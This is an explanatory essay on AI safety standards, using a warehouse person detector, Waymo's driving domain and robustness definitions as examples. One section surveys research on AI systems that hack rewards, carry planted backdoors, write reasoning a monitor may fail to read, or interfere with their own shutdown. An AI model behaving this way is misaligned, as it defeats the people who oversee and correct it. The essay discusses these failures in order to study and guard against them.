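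In slides from 2022, when TR 5469 was still a draft, Egawa and Mariani used the six properties from the warehouse table to illustrate the procedure in general. This may make the six seem more authoritative than they are. The body of the report lists another selection, drawn from a literature review: automation and control, transparency and explainability, the complexity of the environment, resilience to attack, hardware, and the maturity of the technology. At least one of these, the complexity of the environment, is not a property of the AI system.

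### The person detector in three stages

The detector example shows how much each step of the procedure depends on the application. At the data acquisition stage, one desirable property is specifiability, which includes specifying the conditions the images have to cover. Suppose the hazard analysis for the warehouse identifies lighting (good or dim), clothing (pale, dark or high-visibility), posture (standing, crouching or lying) and whether something partly hides the person. That gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations.

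TR 5469 mentions pair-wise coverage as a method, in which every pair of values, such as dim light and crouching, has to appear together in at least some images. Nine well-chosen combinations are enough. The other 27 may never occur in the data, and one of them could be a crouching man in a dark coat in dim light. Covering every group of three values would take at least 18 combinations. The report links the strictness of coverage to how people use the system and how severe the risk is, so the acceptance criterion for the data already depends on the application. Pair-wise coverage could reasonably be enough for the shop, which hardly needs images of people lying down.

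At the knowledge induction stage, specifiability also covers the labelling policy. In TR 5469's road example, two people label each image independently, and a third relabels a random 10% of the data. If each labeller overlooks 5% of the people in dark corners, and their mistakes are unrelated, both overlook the same person in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. But both labellers look at the same dark corners, so their mistakes may be related, and the real figure could be close to 5%. An acceptance criterion that only required the two labellers to agree would not detect these shared mistakes.

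In ordinary safety software, engineers usually design each countermeasure so that it does not interfere with the others, and they test it separately. TR 5469 points out that this fails for a trained network, because training data added to deal with one risk can affect how the network handles another. If the company adds 5,000 images of crouching people, the network may get worse at detecting people behind pallets. The engineers therefore have to repeat the tests for every risk after adding data.

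At the processing stage, verifiability depends on what counts as a correct output. The report suggests measures for single pixels, images, sequences of images and whole data sets. The choice matters for a vehicle because only a measure for sequences can distinguish between two different failures with the same image-level miss rate. At ten images a second, a miss rate of 4% could mean that the network overlooks everyone in one image out of 25, which would delay a stop by a tenth of a second, or that it overlooks one person in 25 for as long as that person is in view.

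Another topic is when testing is complete. Suppose the acceptance criterion is that, with 95% confidence, the detector misses at most 2% of people in each lighting condition. The engineers stage 1,000 independent encounters in good light and count 10 misses. The 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 1.7%, so the detector passes in good light. In dim light they count 40 misses, so it fails. A shorter test of 149 encounters with no misses would also meet the criterion, since 0.98^149 is just under 5%. But a detector with a true miss rate of 1% would pass that test only 22% of the time.

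Finally, the criteria must agree with general principles about acceptable risk that do not depend on the technology. The principles TR 5469 names include ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and GAMAB, a French abbreviation, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. The two can lead to different decisions. Suppose one miss in 50 injures somebody, so the detector's five misses a year lead to 0.1 injuries a year. If trucks with human drivers caused 0.25 injuries a year, the detector satisfies GAMAB. But if a few cheap lamps would brighten the whole warehouse and reduce the misses to 200 × 0.01 = 2 a year, injuries would fall to 0.04 a year, and ALARP would require the company to install the lamps.

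### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology by its role and by how well existing methods can deal with it. The role determines the usage level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, and able to make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, but without automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics |
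| B1, B2 | Only a tool during development, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions in the resulting function |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it |

The warehouse platform in the annex is at level A1, and so is the vehicle that stops when the detector reports a person. The visitor counter is closest to level D, though the shop has no safety function to isolate it from. That would change if the manager used the count to enforce a fire limit of 200 people. With a miss rate of 2.5%, a count of 200 would mean about 205 people in the building, so the network's misses would affect safety.

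The technology class depends on which methods, if any, can reduce the risk sufficiently. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, these standards are sufficient only when combined with additional methods. For Class III, no known set of properties and methods is sufficient. One product can contain technology from more than one class. The software libraries underneath a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

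Both examples in the annex are in Class II because their developers can identify methods for each of the chosen properties. The class therefore depends partly on which properties the developers choose. If they leave out a property that no method can satisfy, a Class III system looks like a Class II system. TR 5469 also notes that the effectiveness of the additional methods differs between applications and usage levels, so the class depends partly on how the technology is used. PAS 8800 does not explicitly use the levels or the classes, but it explains how they correspond to its own approach.

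### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin's counterexample of adaptive flight control is part of a wider objection to the underlying view of AI. In the wording he quotes, the model contains the knowledge, and Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm consults. The algorithm contains little knowledge about the application, so engineers can often check it with the methods of IEC 61508, as they would any other software.

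An adaptive flight controller doesn't fit this description. It has a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, but the neural network is in the controller, where TR 5469 would put the ordinary algorithm. The controller receives a fixed set of information from the model rather than querying it. Wrong commands from the controller change the aircraft's behaviour and may hurt people. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the functional safety of such controllers.

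The published report addresses part of the objection. Ladkin's quotations do not match its text and seem to come from a draft. The final version distinguishes a model from its parameters, instead of an algorithm from a model, and places most of the application knowledge in the parameters. A trained controller also has parameters, so the division no longer misplaces its knowledge. A note also acknowledges that the three-stage diagram omits the feedback loops of AI systems that are tightly integrated into decision-making or that change the real-world situation.

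Neither change covers a controller that keeps learning during a flight. In the report's classification table, levels A1 to C allow learning only during development, and level D is for technology with no influence on safety. The table therefore has no level for a controller that learns in the air and keeps the aircraft flying. Ladkin is right about that case, though a controller that stops learning before take-off now fits reasonably well.

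Ladkin also proposes a shorter list of properties. A model is precise if the questions put to it have definite answers in the real world, accurate if its answers match them, and traceable if it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies its answers. "Is a person in view?" is not a fully precise question, because a hand at the edge of a shelf or a reflection in a window could count either way. It helps to check precision first, because a miss rate means little until someone decides how to count such cases. TR 5469 addresses much the same issue under specifiability.

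Accuracy is harder to apply. Ladkin suggests that an adaptive controller must be accurate on every input in its operating range. If the same rule applied to detectors, any detector with a miss rate above zero would fail, even one that makes a warehouse much safer. Ladkin leaves open how to express his properties in terms of risk, and calls this "the big question".

### The drafts that will replace these documents

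The planned TS 22440 series has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 in May 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements on terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. Developers are meant to use it together with the functional safety standards that apply to their product, so it will not replace IEC 61508. ISO/IEC describes the series as covering all types of AI technology unless otherwise stated, with details specific to machine learning. The series will also cover in general terms how security threats can affect safety.

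The revision of PAS 8800 is at an earlier stage than Part 3 of TS 22440, which is already a committee draft. ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and in March it abandoned a proposal for a new Publicly Available Specification on general requirements. On 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a full International Standard titled *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. The first part will define vocabulary and concepts. According to ISO, the second will contain "AI technology and application agnostic requirements" and a safety life cycle, and later parts will refine these for particular AI methods and examples of use.

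This plan puts the general requirements and their refinements in separate documents, which is tidier than PAS 8800. But "application agnostic" has a limited meaning here, because the whole series covers only series-production road vehicles, excluding mopeds. The requirements can therefore presuppose a vehicle, a road and people who could be hit. Two further projects from June 2026 will add detail, one on methods and metrics for evaluating AI safety in road vehicles and the other on applying PAS 8800 to automotive use cases.

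### Lists from AI safety research

AI safety researchers have made their own lists, usually by asking how a system could go wrong rather than what a safety argument needs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, is an influential early example. It describes five problems, using a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (negative side effects), or switch off its camera so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). People cannot check everything it does (scalable oversight). It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or carry habits from an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

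Several of these problems later appeared in the standards. TR 5469 discusses reward hacking and safe exploration by name. Its example of reward hacking is a camera system that earns a reward for detecting people. The system can score well by following the same people while missing critical events elsewhere. The report has no headings for side effects or scalable oversight, perhaps because a safety function has one narrow task and engineers expect to check it before installation. A person detector trained on labelled images doesn't choose where to look, so most of the 2016 list does not apply to it, although distributional shift does.

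*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues is broader, grouping research under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring includes noticing unusual inputs and finding hidden functions in a model, such as a backdoor that an attacker planted during training. Alignment concerns whether a system pursues what people actually want. Systemic safety concerns the setting in which people use AI, and includes work such as improving cyber defences. Because it is not a property of a particular model, testing the person detector could not establish it.

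More recent lists concern language models that work as agents, using computers to carry out long tasks. Such models often write out their reasoning before they act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers should measure how well a monitor can detect intended misbehaviour from this text, and consider the result when training and releasing models. They call this kind of monitoring fragile because changes in training could make the written reasoning less informative. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026), a model should also not undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, and should behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

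| List | What it mainly describes | What it includes that most others leave out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, warehouse example | A trained component in a safety function | Specifiability, verifiability |
| Ladkin | A model that answers questions | Precision of the questions |
| Amodei and colleagues | An agent that learns by acting | Side effects, safe exploration |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Models and the institutions around them | Hidden functions, cyber defence |
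| Korbak and colleagues; Anthropic | Language models that act as agents | Monitorable reasoning, acceptance of shutdown |

Much of the difference comes from the systems each group had in mind. Functional safety engineers look for properties they can specify and verify, because an assessor will ask for evidence. They can mostly ignore whether a system accepts shutdown. On a warehouse vehicle, for example, the emergency stop cuts power to the motor, and the network can't prevent it. But if an agent can copy files, start programs and change settings on the computer that runs it, a stop command may work only if the agent does not interfere. The argument that the risk is tolerable must then include a premise about the agent's behaviour.

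ISO/IEC 22989 comes closest to this with controllability, which concerns outside intervention. The definition doesn't distinguish between a system with no stop button and one that works around its stop button, though the remedies are quite different. Safety documents for road vehicles have begun to touch on such questions. ISO's 2024 draft of PAS 8800 had a short section titled "Alignment of intention" in its annex on development measures, next to the sections on monitoring and on the hardware that runs the model.

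Monitorability of reasoning passes the test of removal only in some deployments. If a company relies on a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and blocks dangerous actions, the safety argument fails once the reasoning stops being informative. If the agent can only draft text that a person checks line by line, the safety argument may not need monitorability. A person detector produces no written reasoning, so the property does not apply to it.

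## Stating the domain for which a property is claimed

Once engineers have chosen a property such as robustness, they have to state the inputs for which they claim it. A general definition does not specify these inputs, which depend on the application. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on proving the robustness of neural networks, calls them the domain and defines it as the "set of possible inputs to a neural network", described by attributes of the environment (ISO, 2023). An attribute is any characteristic that a person or a machine can measure or sort into categories. The standard describes robustness as "inseparable from the domain" in which the network operates.

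The standard requires only that clearly defined attributes determine the domain. It also recommends that the description be sufficient for the system to do its tasks as intended, and that the training data represent what the network will receive in use. A developer can meet the requirement without naming any use, since "20 to 1,000 lux" means the same in every building, but following the first recommendation requires considering the system's tasks.

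### A domain for the person detector

ISO gives the example of software that captures faces. Each face has to measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, with more than 70% of it visible. The software works best with the camera level with the face, and gets worse at steep angles. The company that makes the person detector could write something similar, here with invented figures:

| Attribute | Stated range | How someone can check it |
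|---|---|---|
| Light at floor level | 20 to 1,000 lux, "dim" below 100 | Light sensor, even during operation |
| Distance from camera | 1 to 12 metres | Tape measure during tests |
| Share of body visible | At least half | A person looks at the test images |
| Posture | Standing, crouching or lying | A person looks at the test images |
| Camera | One named model, lens cleaned daily | Purchase and cleaning records |

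With this table, somebody can check the claim that the detector "misses at most 4% of people in dim light". If the detector misses a man 15 metres away, the claim is still true, even if the vehicle is fast enough for the miss to matter.

The table mentions neither the warehouse nor the shop, and each customer can compare it with their own building. But the right choice of ranges depends on the use. The shop doesn't need the domain to include people lying down. The company could also drop dim light from the domain, which would lower the worst miss rate it has to report from 4% to 1% without changing the network, but the claim would then not cover half of the encounters in the warehouse.

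A domain specifies which inputs can occur, but not how often. The overall miss rates of 1.3% and 2.5% calculated earlier were for the same domain, but with different shares of dim light, so a claim about an average also needs an input distribution.

### Scenes and pixel arrays

The table describes scenes, but the network receives images as arrays of numbers. Let *w* be a scene, *a*(*w*) its attributes, *A* the stated ranges and *g*(*w*) the image the camera produces. The scenes in the domain are {*w* : *a*(*w*) ∈ *A*}, and the corresponding inputs are {*g*(*w*) : *a*(*w*) ∈ *A*}. The ISO definition uses "domain" for the inputs but describes them in terms of the scenes.

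The two descriptions match only for a particular camera. A face 16 cm wide fills 40 pixels at 4 metres if the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, but at 2 metres if it is 500. A greasy lens also changes *g*, so the table has to include the camera and how its lens is cleaned.

Describing the arrays directly is harder. ISO counts at most 256^(3*n*) different colour images with *n* pixels and 8 bits per colour. For a 640 by 480 image, that number has about 2.2 million digits. Nearly all of these images look like static and would never come from a camera. No simple rule about pixel values identifies the images in which at least half of a body is visible, and a program that could do so would already do much of what the detector is meant to do. The task is easier when each input has its own meaning, as in the standard's example of collision avoidance between aircraft. Engineers can then state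 the valid range of each input in the specification.

This difference also affects what the system can check while it runs. The warehouse vehicle can carry a light sensor and stop below 20 lux, but it can't stop whenever less than half of a person is visible, because it would have to detect the person first.

### Operational design domains on roads and in aviation

In automated driving, the domain for which a property is claimed is usually called the operational design domain (ODD). California's regulations define it as the domain in which an automated system "is designed to properly operate", and give an explicitly open-ended list that mentions geographic area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles requires most manufacturers to certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended ODD when they first apply to deploy driverless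 cars.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) shows how broad such a domain can be. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In California, its domain covers all types of road within the mapped areas, including freeways, at all speed limits, day or night. It includes all rain and fog and excludes only roads with widespread snow or ice. Waymo can impose narrower limits at particular times or near certain road features. If a car meets conditions outside the limits that apply, Waymo intends it to reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping somewhere safe.

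This is much coarser than the detector's table. It describes the trips a whole car may make, and gives no figures for fog density or how much of a pedestrian the cameras have to see. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead uses two descriptions, one for the operational domain of the overall system and one for the ODD of the machine-learning part inside it. For the warehouse, the first would cover aisle width, floor slope and load, and the second would be the detector's table. Comparing the two would reveal a gap if, for example, the vehicle may drive at 5 lux but the network's domain starts at 20 lux.

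The contents of an ODD also differ between the two industries. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the scenarios that developers use for road vehicles with its own approach for aircraft, which starts from data. A scenario, such as a child running out from behind a parked van at dusk, captures a sequence of events and several conditions at once. A list of ranges does not, but it makes it easier to measure how much of the domain the data cover.

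*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, finds that aviation developers have no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposes a tabular language for doing so. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA nevertheless asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

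### How a stated domain can fail

The simplest way for a stated domain to fail is by omitting a relevant attribute. Suppose the warehouse floor has been polished, and reflections of the lamps now break up the outline of anyone standing near them. The detector's miss rate rises even though light, distance, visibility and posture are all within range. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical tests of robustness, describes two ways to look for such conditions. Engineers can work top-down, breaking the environment into weather, lighting and so on, or bottom-up, collecting failures from the field to find categories they had missed. The bottom-up method would reveal the problem with the floor only after the detector had missed someone. The draft also notes that choosing attributes is often not straightforward.

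A domain can list every relevant attribute while rare combinations of them are still overlooked. Suppose half of the warehouse encounters happen in dim light, and the person is crouching in 2%, wearing a dark coat in 20% and partly hidden in 10%. If these attributes were independent, all four would coincide in 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02% of encounters. That is once in 25 years at 200 encounters a year, or about two examples in 10,000 randomly collected images. The attributes probably aren't independent, since people often crouch beside the shelves that hide them, so the true figure could be several times higher. The ISO/IEC draft requires tests on "meaningful combinations" of perturbations, and engineers have to decide which ones are meaningful.

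In April 2026, the domain for Waymo's cars included all rain and all speed limits, but on faster roads the software could slow a car and then let it drive into standing water. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes an empty car that encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA, Waymo narrowed the scope of its operations with more weather restrictions as an interim remedy.

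Finally, an input can satisfy the whole description and still be unlike the training data. The detector's domain starts at 20 lux, but perhaps every dim training image came from a building lit at 80 to 100 lux. An image taken at 25 lux would then be inside the domain but out of distribution. Conversely, if the company had trained the network on some images taken at 10 lux, such images would resemble the training data but lie outside the domain.

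The ISO/IEC draft blurs this distinction. It uses "out-of-distribution" both for conditions that typically occur outside the intended domain and for familiar inputs in different proportions. For example, if a speech recognition system is meant for equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the speakers are men, the draft treats the resulting change in performance as a robustness concern, although no single speaker is outside the domain. Engineers would collect darker training images for the detector, but for the speech system they could start by recalculating the average.

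### Waymo on California's freeways

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo pointed out that the incident on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

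Waymo's domain statement includes freeways and makes no exception for closures, so it seems to cover construction zones even though it doesn't mention them. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles within their ODD before they can return to freeways. The DMV therefore treats both as part of the domain, so the cars failed inside it.

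Waymo also knew that its cars could enter freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, the company described 13 earlier cases. Six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, and seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Adding a row for construction zones to the domain statement could have led to better tests, but it would not by itself have corrected the software's priorities. Waymo installed new software in June and began to resume freeway rides that month, but its cars entered another closure in November.

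The minimal risk condition was of limited use here. Even if Waymo had excluded construction zones from the domain, a car that failed to recognize one would not detect that it had left the domain, so leaving it would not trigger a stop.

Waymo reports that, over all its driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This average can be correct even if the cars handle construction zones badly, because they drive so few of their miles there.

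The DMV dealt with the hazard by shrinking the domain. The cars could still give rides on surface streets, where Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. Removing a road type is much quicker than correcting the software, but it works only to the extent that the new domain excludes the hazard. City streets also have construction zones, though traffic there is slower. Later in November, Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

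### Language models without a stated domain

Waymo has a domain that a regulator can shrink, but makers of general-purpose language models don't define such a narrow domain. They publish lists of forbidden uses, but a rule against writing malware doesn't help a hospital find out how well a model summarizes its discharge letters.

The formal definition is easy to satisfy but not much help. ISO treats English sentences as an unbounded domain because there are infinitely many, and suggests maximum length as one attribute to bound it. A model that accepts up to 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has roughly 10^500,000 possible inputs. This limit is clear, but it doesn't exclude any topic or task.

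The meaning of "in-domain" is uncertain for a general-purpose model. The December 2025 ISO/IEC draft illustrates the term with a speech recognition system designed for German as spoken in Germany. Technical terms borrowed from English are unusual but inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside. Test results on Austrian German show users what to expect without implying that the developer designed the system for that variety. This distinction works because the developer limited the domain to one variety of German. If a general-purpose model answers questions in any variety, nobody has decided whether Austrian German is inside or outside its domain.

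The training data can also serve as the boundary, so that "out-of-distribution" means unlike the text from which the model learned. But developers seldom publish that text in full, and it covers so much of the web that few everyday questions are completely unlike it. Novelty is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on which aspects of a question are compared. A question about Austrian tenancy law may use common words in a common form, yet concern a rule that hardly appears in the training text.

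The boundary of the domain is clearer when a system has a specific use. If an Austrian bank builds an assistant for questions about its accounts, the domain includes Austrian German, typing errors and unfinished sentences. A question about chest pain is outside that domain, even if the model was trained on many medical pages, but it would be in-domain for a clinic that uses the same model.

Under the ISO/IEC draft, an organization that assesses robustness statistically has to document the intended domain of use and its attributes, and set thresholds in advance that suit the specific use case. The maker of a general-purpose model can't do this for uses it has never heard of, but the deployer, the company that puts the model to use, can do it for its own use. This is the main argument for making the deployer supply the domain. The EU AI Act similarly places the legal duties of a provider on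 a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

But the deployer knows the use better than it knows the model. The bank can't inspect the training text to see which of its customers' questions are unusual, and the maker may update the model after the bank has tested it. The bank has less control over its inputs than the warehouse, which can install lamps. Customers type whatever they like, so the bank needs a filter that passes unsuitable questions to staff, and the safety argument must account for the filter's errors.

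The argument is weaker still for people who use a general chatbot directly. Each question they ask implies its own domain, but they can hardly test the model on a thousand similar questions before relying on the answer. Only the maker can run such tests, and it has to guess the domains. It can help by reporting results for many domains separately. The Austrian bank could use a score for banking questions in Austrian German, but would learn little from one average over every language and subject.

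## What robustness means once its terms are filled in

A testable claim of robustness states what the system maintains, against which changes, over which domain and within what tolerance. For the person detector, such a claim could be that its miss rate (what it maintains) rises by at most 2 percentage points (the tolerance) when the light goes from good to dim (the change), for people 1 to 12 metres away with at least half of the body visible (the domain). This claim is false because the miss rate rises from 1% to 4%, but it would be true with a tolerance of 3 points.

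Researchers write such claims in an average-case form or a worst-case form. Let *f* be the model, *X* the domain, *C* the set of allowed changes and *t* the tolerance. The average-case form compares scores:

*P*₀ − E[*P*(*c*)] ≤ *t*

Here *P*₀ is the performance on unchanged inputs from *X*, *P*(*c*) is the performance after the change *c*, and E is the average over the changes in *C*, weighted by how often they occur. The worst-case form leaves performance out and looks at single outputs:

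*f*(*c*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *X* and every *c* in *C*

No allowed change may alter the output for any input, so the tolerance is zero. If the output is a number, such as a distance, engineers can instead let it vary by up to *t*.

### A classifier with two inputs

Whether a classifier counts as robust can depend on how changes to its input are measured. For example, one simple classifier takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and reports a person if the score 2*a* − *b* is above zero. At (1, 1) the score is 1, so it reports a person.

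If each number may change by up to ε, the most damaging change lowers *a* by ε and raises *b* by ε, which reduces the score by 2ε + ε = 3ε. The decision is therefore safe from any change below 1/3 per coordinate. If the limit is instead on the straight-line distance the point moves, the score can fall by at most √(2² + 1²) = √5 per unit of distance, so the decision is safe from any move shorter than 1/√5, or about 0.447. The shortest harmful move ends at (0.6, 1.2). It changes *a* by 0.4, which is more than 1/3, but changes *b* by only 0.2. If the limit is on the sum of the sizes of the two changes, the most damaging change alters only *a*, and the safe limit is 1/2.

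*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves the first two rules for linear scores with any number of inputs. The rule for changes per coordinate divides the score by the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the rule for straight-line distance divides it by the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients.

The safe change also depends on the units. Recording *a* in tenths turns the same input into (10, 1) and the score into 0.2*a* − *b*. Every decision stays the same, but the safe change per coordinate is now 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Calling a model "robust up to 0.4" therefore means little without stating the units and the measure of distance.

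### Passing on average and failing in the worst case

Suppose *a* and *b* each vary at random by up to 0.4 around (1, 1), with all values equally likely, and "person" remains the right answer. The decision changes in 1 case out of 64, or 1.6%. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the classifier passes the average-case form at this input. It fails the worst-case form because the point (0.6, 1.4) is within the allowed range and scores −0.2.

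If a system's outputs don't change, its performance doesn't either, provided that both forms of robustness use the same inputs and changes, and the changes don't affect the right answers. But people often use different changes for the two forms. For example, a detector whose outputs stay the same under every tiny change to the pixels may still miss four times as many people in dimmer light.

The gap between the two forms grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 numbers. If a linear score gives them all coefficients of the same size and each number can change by up to ε, the worst combination of changes shifts the score by about 1,660 times the standard deviation produced by random changes. When the score is 10 of these standard deviations from zero, random noise will practically never flip the decision, but an attacker who controls every number can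 flip it by changing each one by only 0.6% of the allowed amount. Real networks are not linear, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses a linear calculation to explain why many slight changes can add up to a wrong answer.

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) defined corruption robustness as average accuracy under changes such as fog, blur and sensor noise. This average does not show how far accuracy falls from its level on clean images, so they measured that decline separately. ResNet networks, then fairly new, made fewer errors on corrupted images than the older AlexNet, but their accuracy fell almost as much.

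For adversarial robustness, their formula takes the lowest accuracy that can result from adding the same small change to every image. An attacker who can choose a different change for each image may lower accuracy further. For example, suppose the right answer is "person" for (1, 1) and "nobody" for (0, 1), where the score is −1, and each coordinate can change by up to 0.4. Lowering *a* and raising *b* for both points makes the first answer wrong but pushes the second score further below zero, so accuracy is 50%. If the attacker instead raises *a* and lowers *b* for the second point only, both answers are wrong and accuracy falls to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses this stricter version, which takes the worst case around each input separately.

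A compromise is to require that the output stay the same under a stated share of the changes around each input. The 2025 thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* calls this general approach probabilistic robustness and presents it as a middle ground between brittle average-case training and overly conservative worst-case training. At (1, 1), the small classifier would pass if the required share were 98%. Because the rule applies to each input separately, many easy inputs can't make up for one whose answer flips half the time, as they could in an average over all inputs.

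### Freiesleben and Grote's account

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a philosophical account with a similar structure. They describe robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. A target *T* is robust to a modifier *M* if

*d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ *α* for every *m* in the modifier's domain

where *d* is a measure of distance and *α* is the tolerance. Their terms match the four questions above only partly:

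| Question | Freiesleben and Grote's term | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system maintain? | Target | Miss rate |
| Against which changes? | Modifier, with its domain | Light, from good to dim |
| Over which inputs? | No separate term | People 1 to 12 metres away, at least half visible |
| Within what tolerance? | Target tolerance | A rise of at most 2 points |

In Freiesleben and Grote's scheme, "domain" means the range of changes, whereas in the ISO/IEC standards it means the set of possible inputs. To state the inputs, an engineer using their scheme has to include them in the target, for instance as "the miss rate for people within 12 metres".

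The notation do(*M* = *m*) means that somebody sets the modifier to *m*, which can give a different result from observing cases where it already has that value. Suppose the warehouse is dim mainly at night, when everyone wears a high-visibility vest. The recorded miss rate in dim light might then be only 2%, because the vests compensate for the darkness. If a lighting circuit failed in the daytime, the rate would be 4%. Records from dim conditions would make the detector look more robust than it is. The robustness claim concerns what would happen if somebody cut the lights, so it can be true even if nobody does.

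The formula must hold for every *m*, so it does not weight conditions by frequency. With a tolerance of 2 points, the detector fails because of dim light alone. It passes the average-case form if half of the encounters are in dim light, because the overall miss rate of 2.5% is only 1.5 points above the rate in good light. Freiesleben and Grote place weighting by likelihood under a different concept, uncertainty quantification. Their distinction would exclude much of what researchers call robustness, unless the whole mixture of lighting is treated as a single value of the modifier.

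The formula needs two changes to serve as a safety criterion. First, it should limit only declines in performance, since a safety engineer would not want to reject an improvement. Because a distance counts changes in either direction, a detector that starts in dim light and improves from 4% to 1% fails for having changed by 3 percentage points. Second, the criterion needs a minimum level of performance as well as a tolerance, because the formula, like the ISO/IEC definition, accepts a detector that performs equally badly in any light. Freiesleben and Grote recognize this problem and consider an analysis of robustness meaningful only if the model already performs well under training conditions.

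They also argue that it makes little sense to demand stability under all possible changes, because performance always drops under some conditions. Their account is broader than the ISO/IEC definition because the target can be something other than performance. For example, it could be an explanation, such as the highlighted part of an image that led to a detection. They mention that some highlighting methods gave stable results even when the model itself changed. Such robustness is a defect, because an explanation of a model should depend on the model.

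### Corruption, attack and hardware fault

Natural corruptions are changes to an input that nobody intends to mislead the model, such as fog, a greasy lens or image compression, though researchers often imitate them with software. An adversarial perturbation is designed to mislead the model. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) likewise distinguishes the two by intent. The same smear on a lens could be either, but intent affects how often it will occur. A warehouse can estimate how often its lenses get dirty, so average performance is a useful measure. The worst case matters more with an attacker, who can apply a smear that hides people every day after finding one.

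The two kinds of change also usually look different. According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), adversarial perturbations are typically fine, meaningless noise, while fog and blur alter the structure of the whole image. Fog can brighten a dark coat by 100 steps on a scale of 256, whereas researchers studying attacks often allow changes of about 8 steps per pixel. A guarantee for all changes of up to 8 steps would not cover such fog. Still, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against adversarial perturbations helped substantially against common ones, although attackers had already found a way around it.

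A hardware fault can change the model while the input stays the same. The usual 32-bit format for decimal numbers stores the number 2 as a single 1 and 31 0s. If a fault flips the 1 to 0, the coefficient 2 becomes 0, and the score at (1, 1) falls from 1 to −1. The safe limit of 1/3 doesn't cover this fault because it applies to changes in *a* and *b*. To include such faults in the formulas, engineers have to compare *f* with a faulty version *f*′ on the same inputs.

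People also change the model on purpose. A company may store the detector's coefficients with fewer digits so that the detector can run on a cheaper chip. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, recommends checking that the converted network still meets the thresholds it met before. An attacker can also change the model by tampering with its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that a defence against altered inputs may not detect this tampering.

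### One input or every input

Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines it as every input within a distance ε of the original getting the same answer. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the published standard 24029-2, gives the example of a car image that the network should still classify as a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A guarantee for that image does not extend to a second car image. The small classifier's limit of 1/3 is also local. At (1, 1.9) the classifier still reports a person, but the score is only 0.1 and the limit is 1/30.

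Global robustness concerns all inputs in the domain, which is what a buyer would like. The obvious definition is that no change smaller than some fixed ε may alter the answer for any input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) points out that no classifier with a boundary between answers, such as "person" and "nobody", can meet this requirement. Two inputs just either side of the boundary would have to get the same answer.

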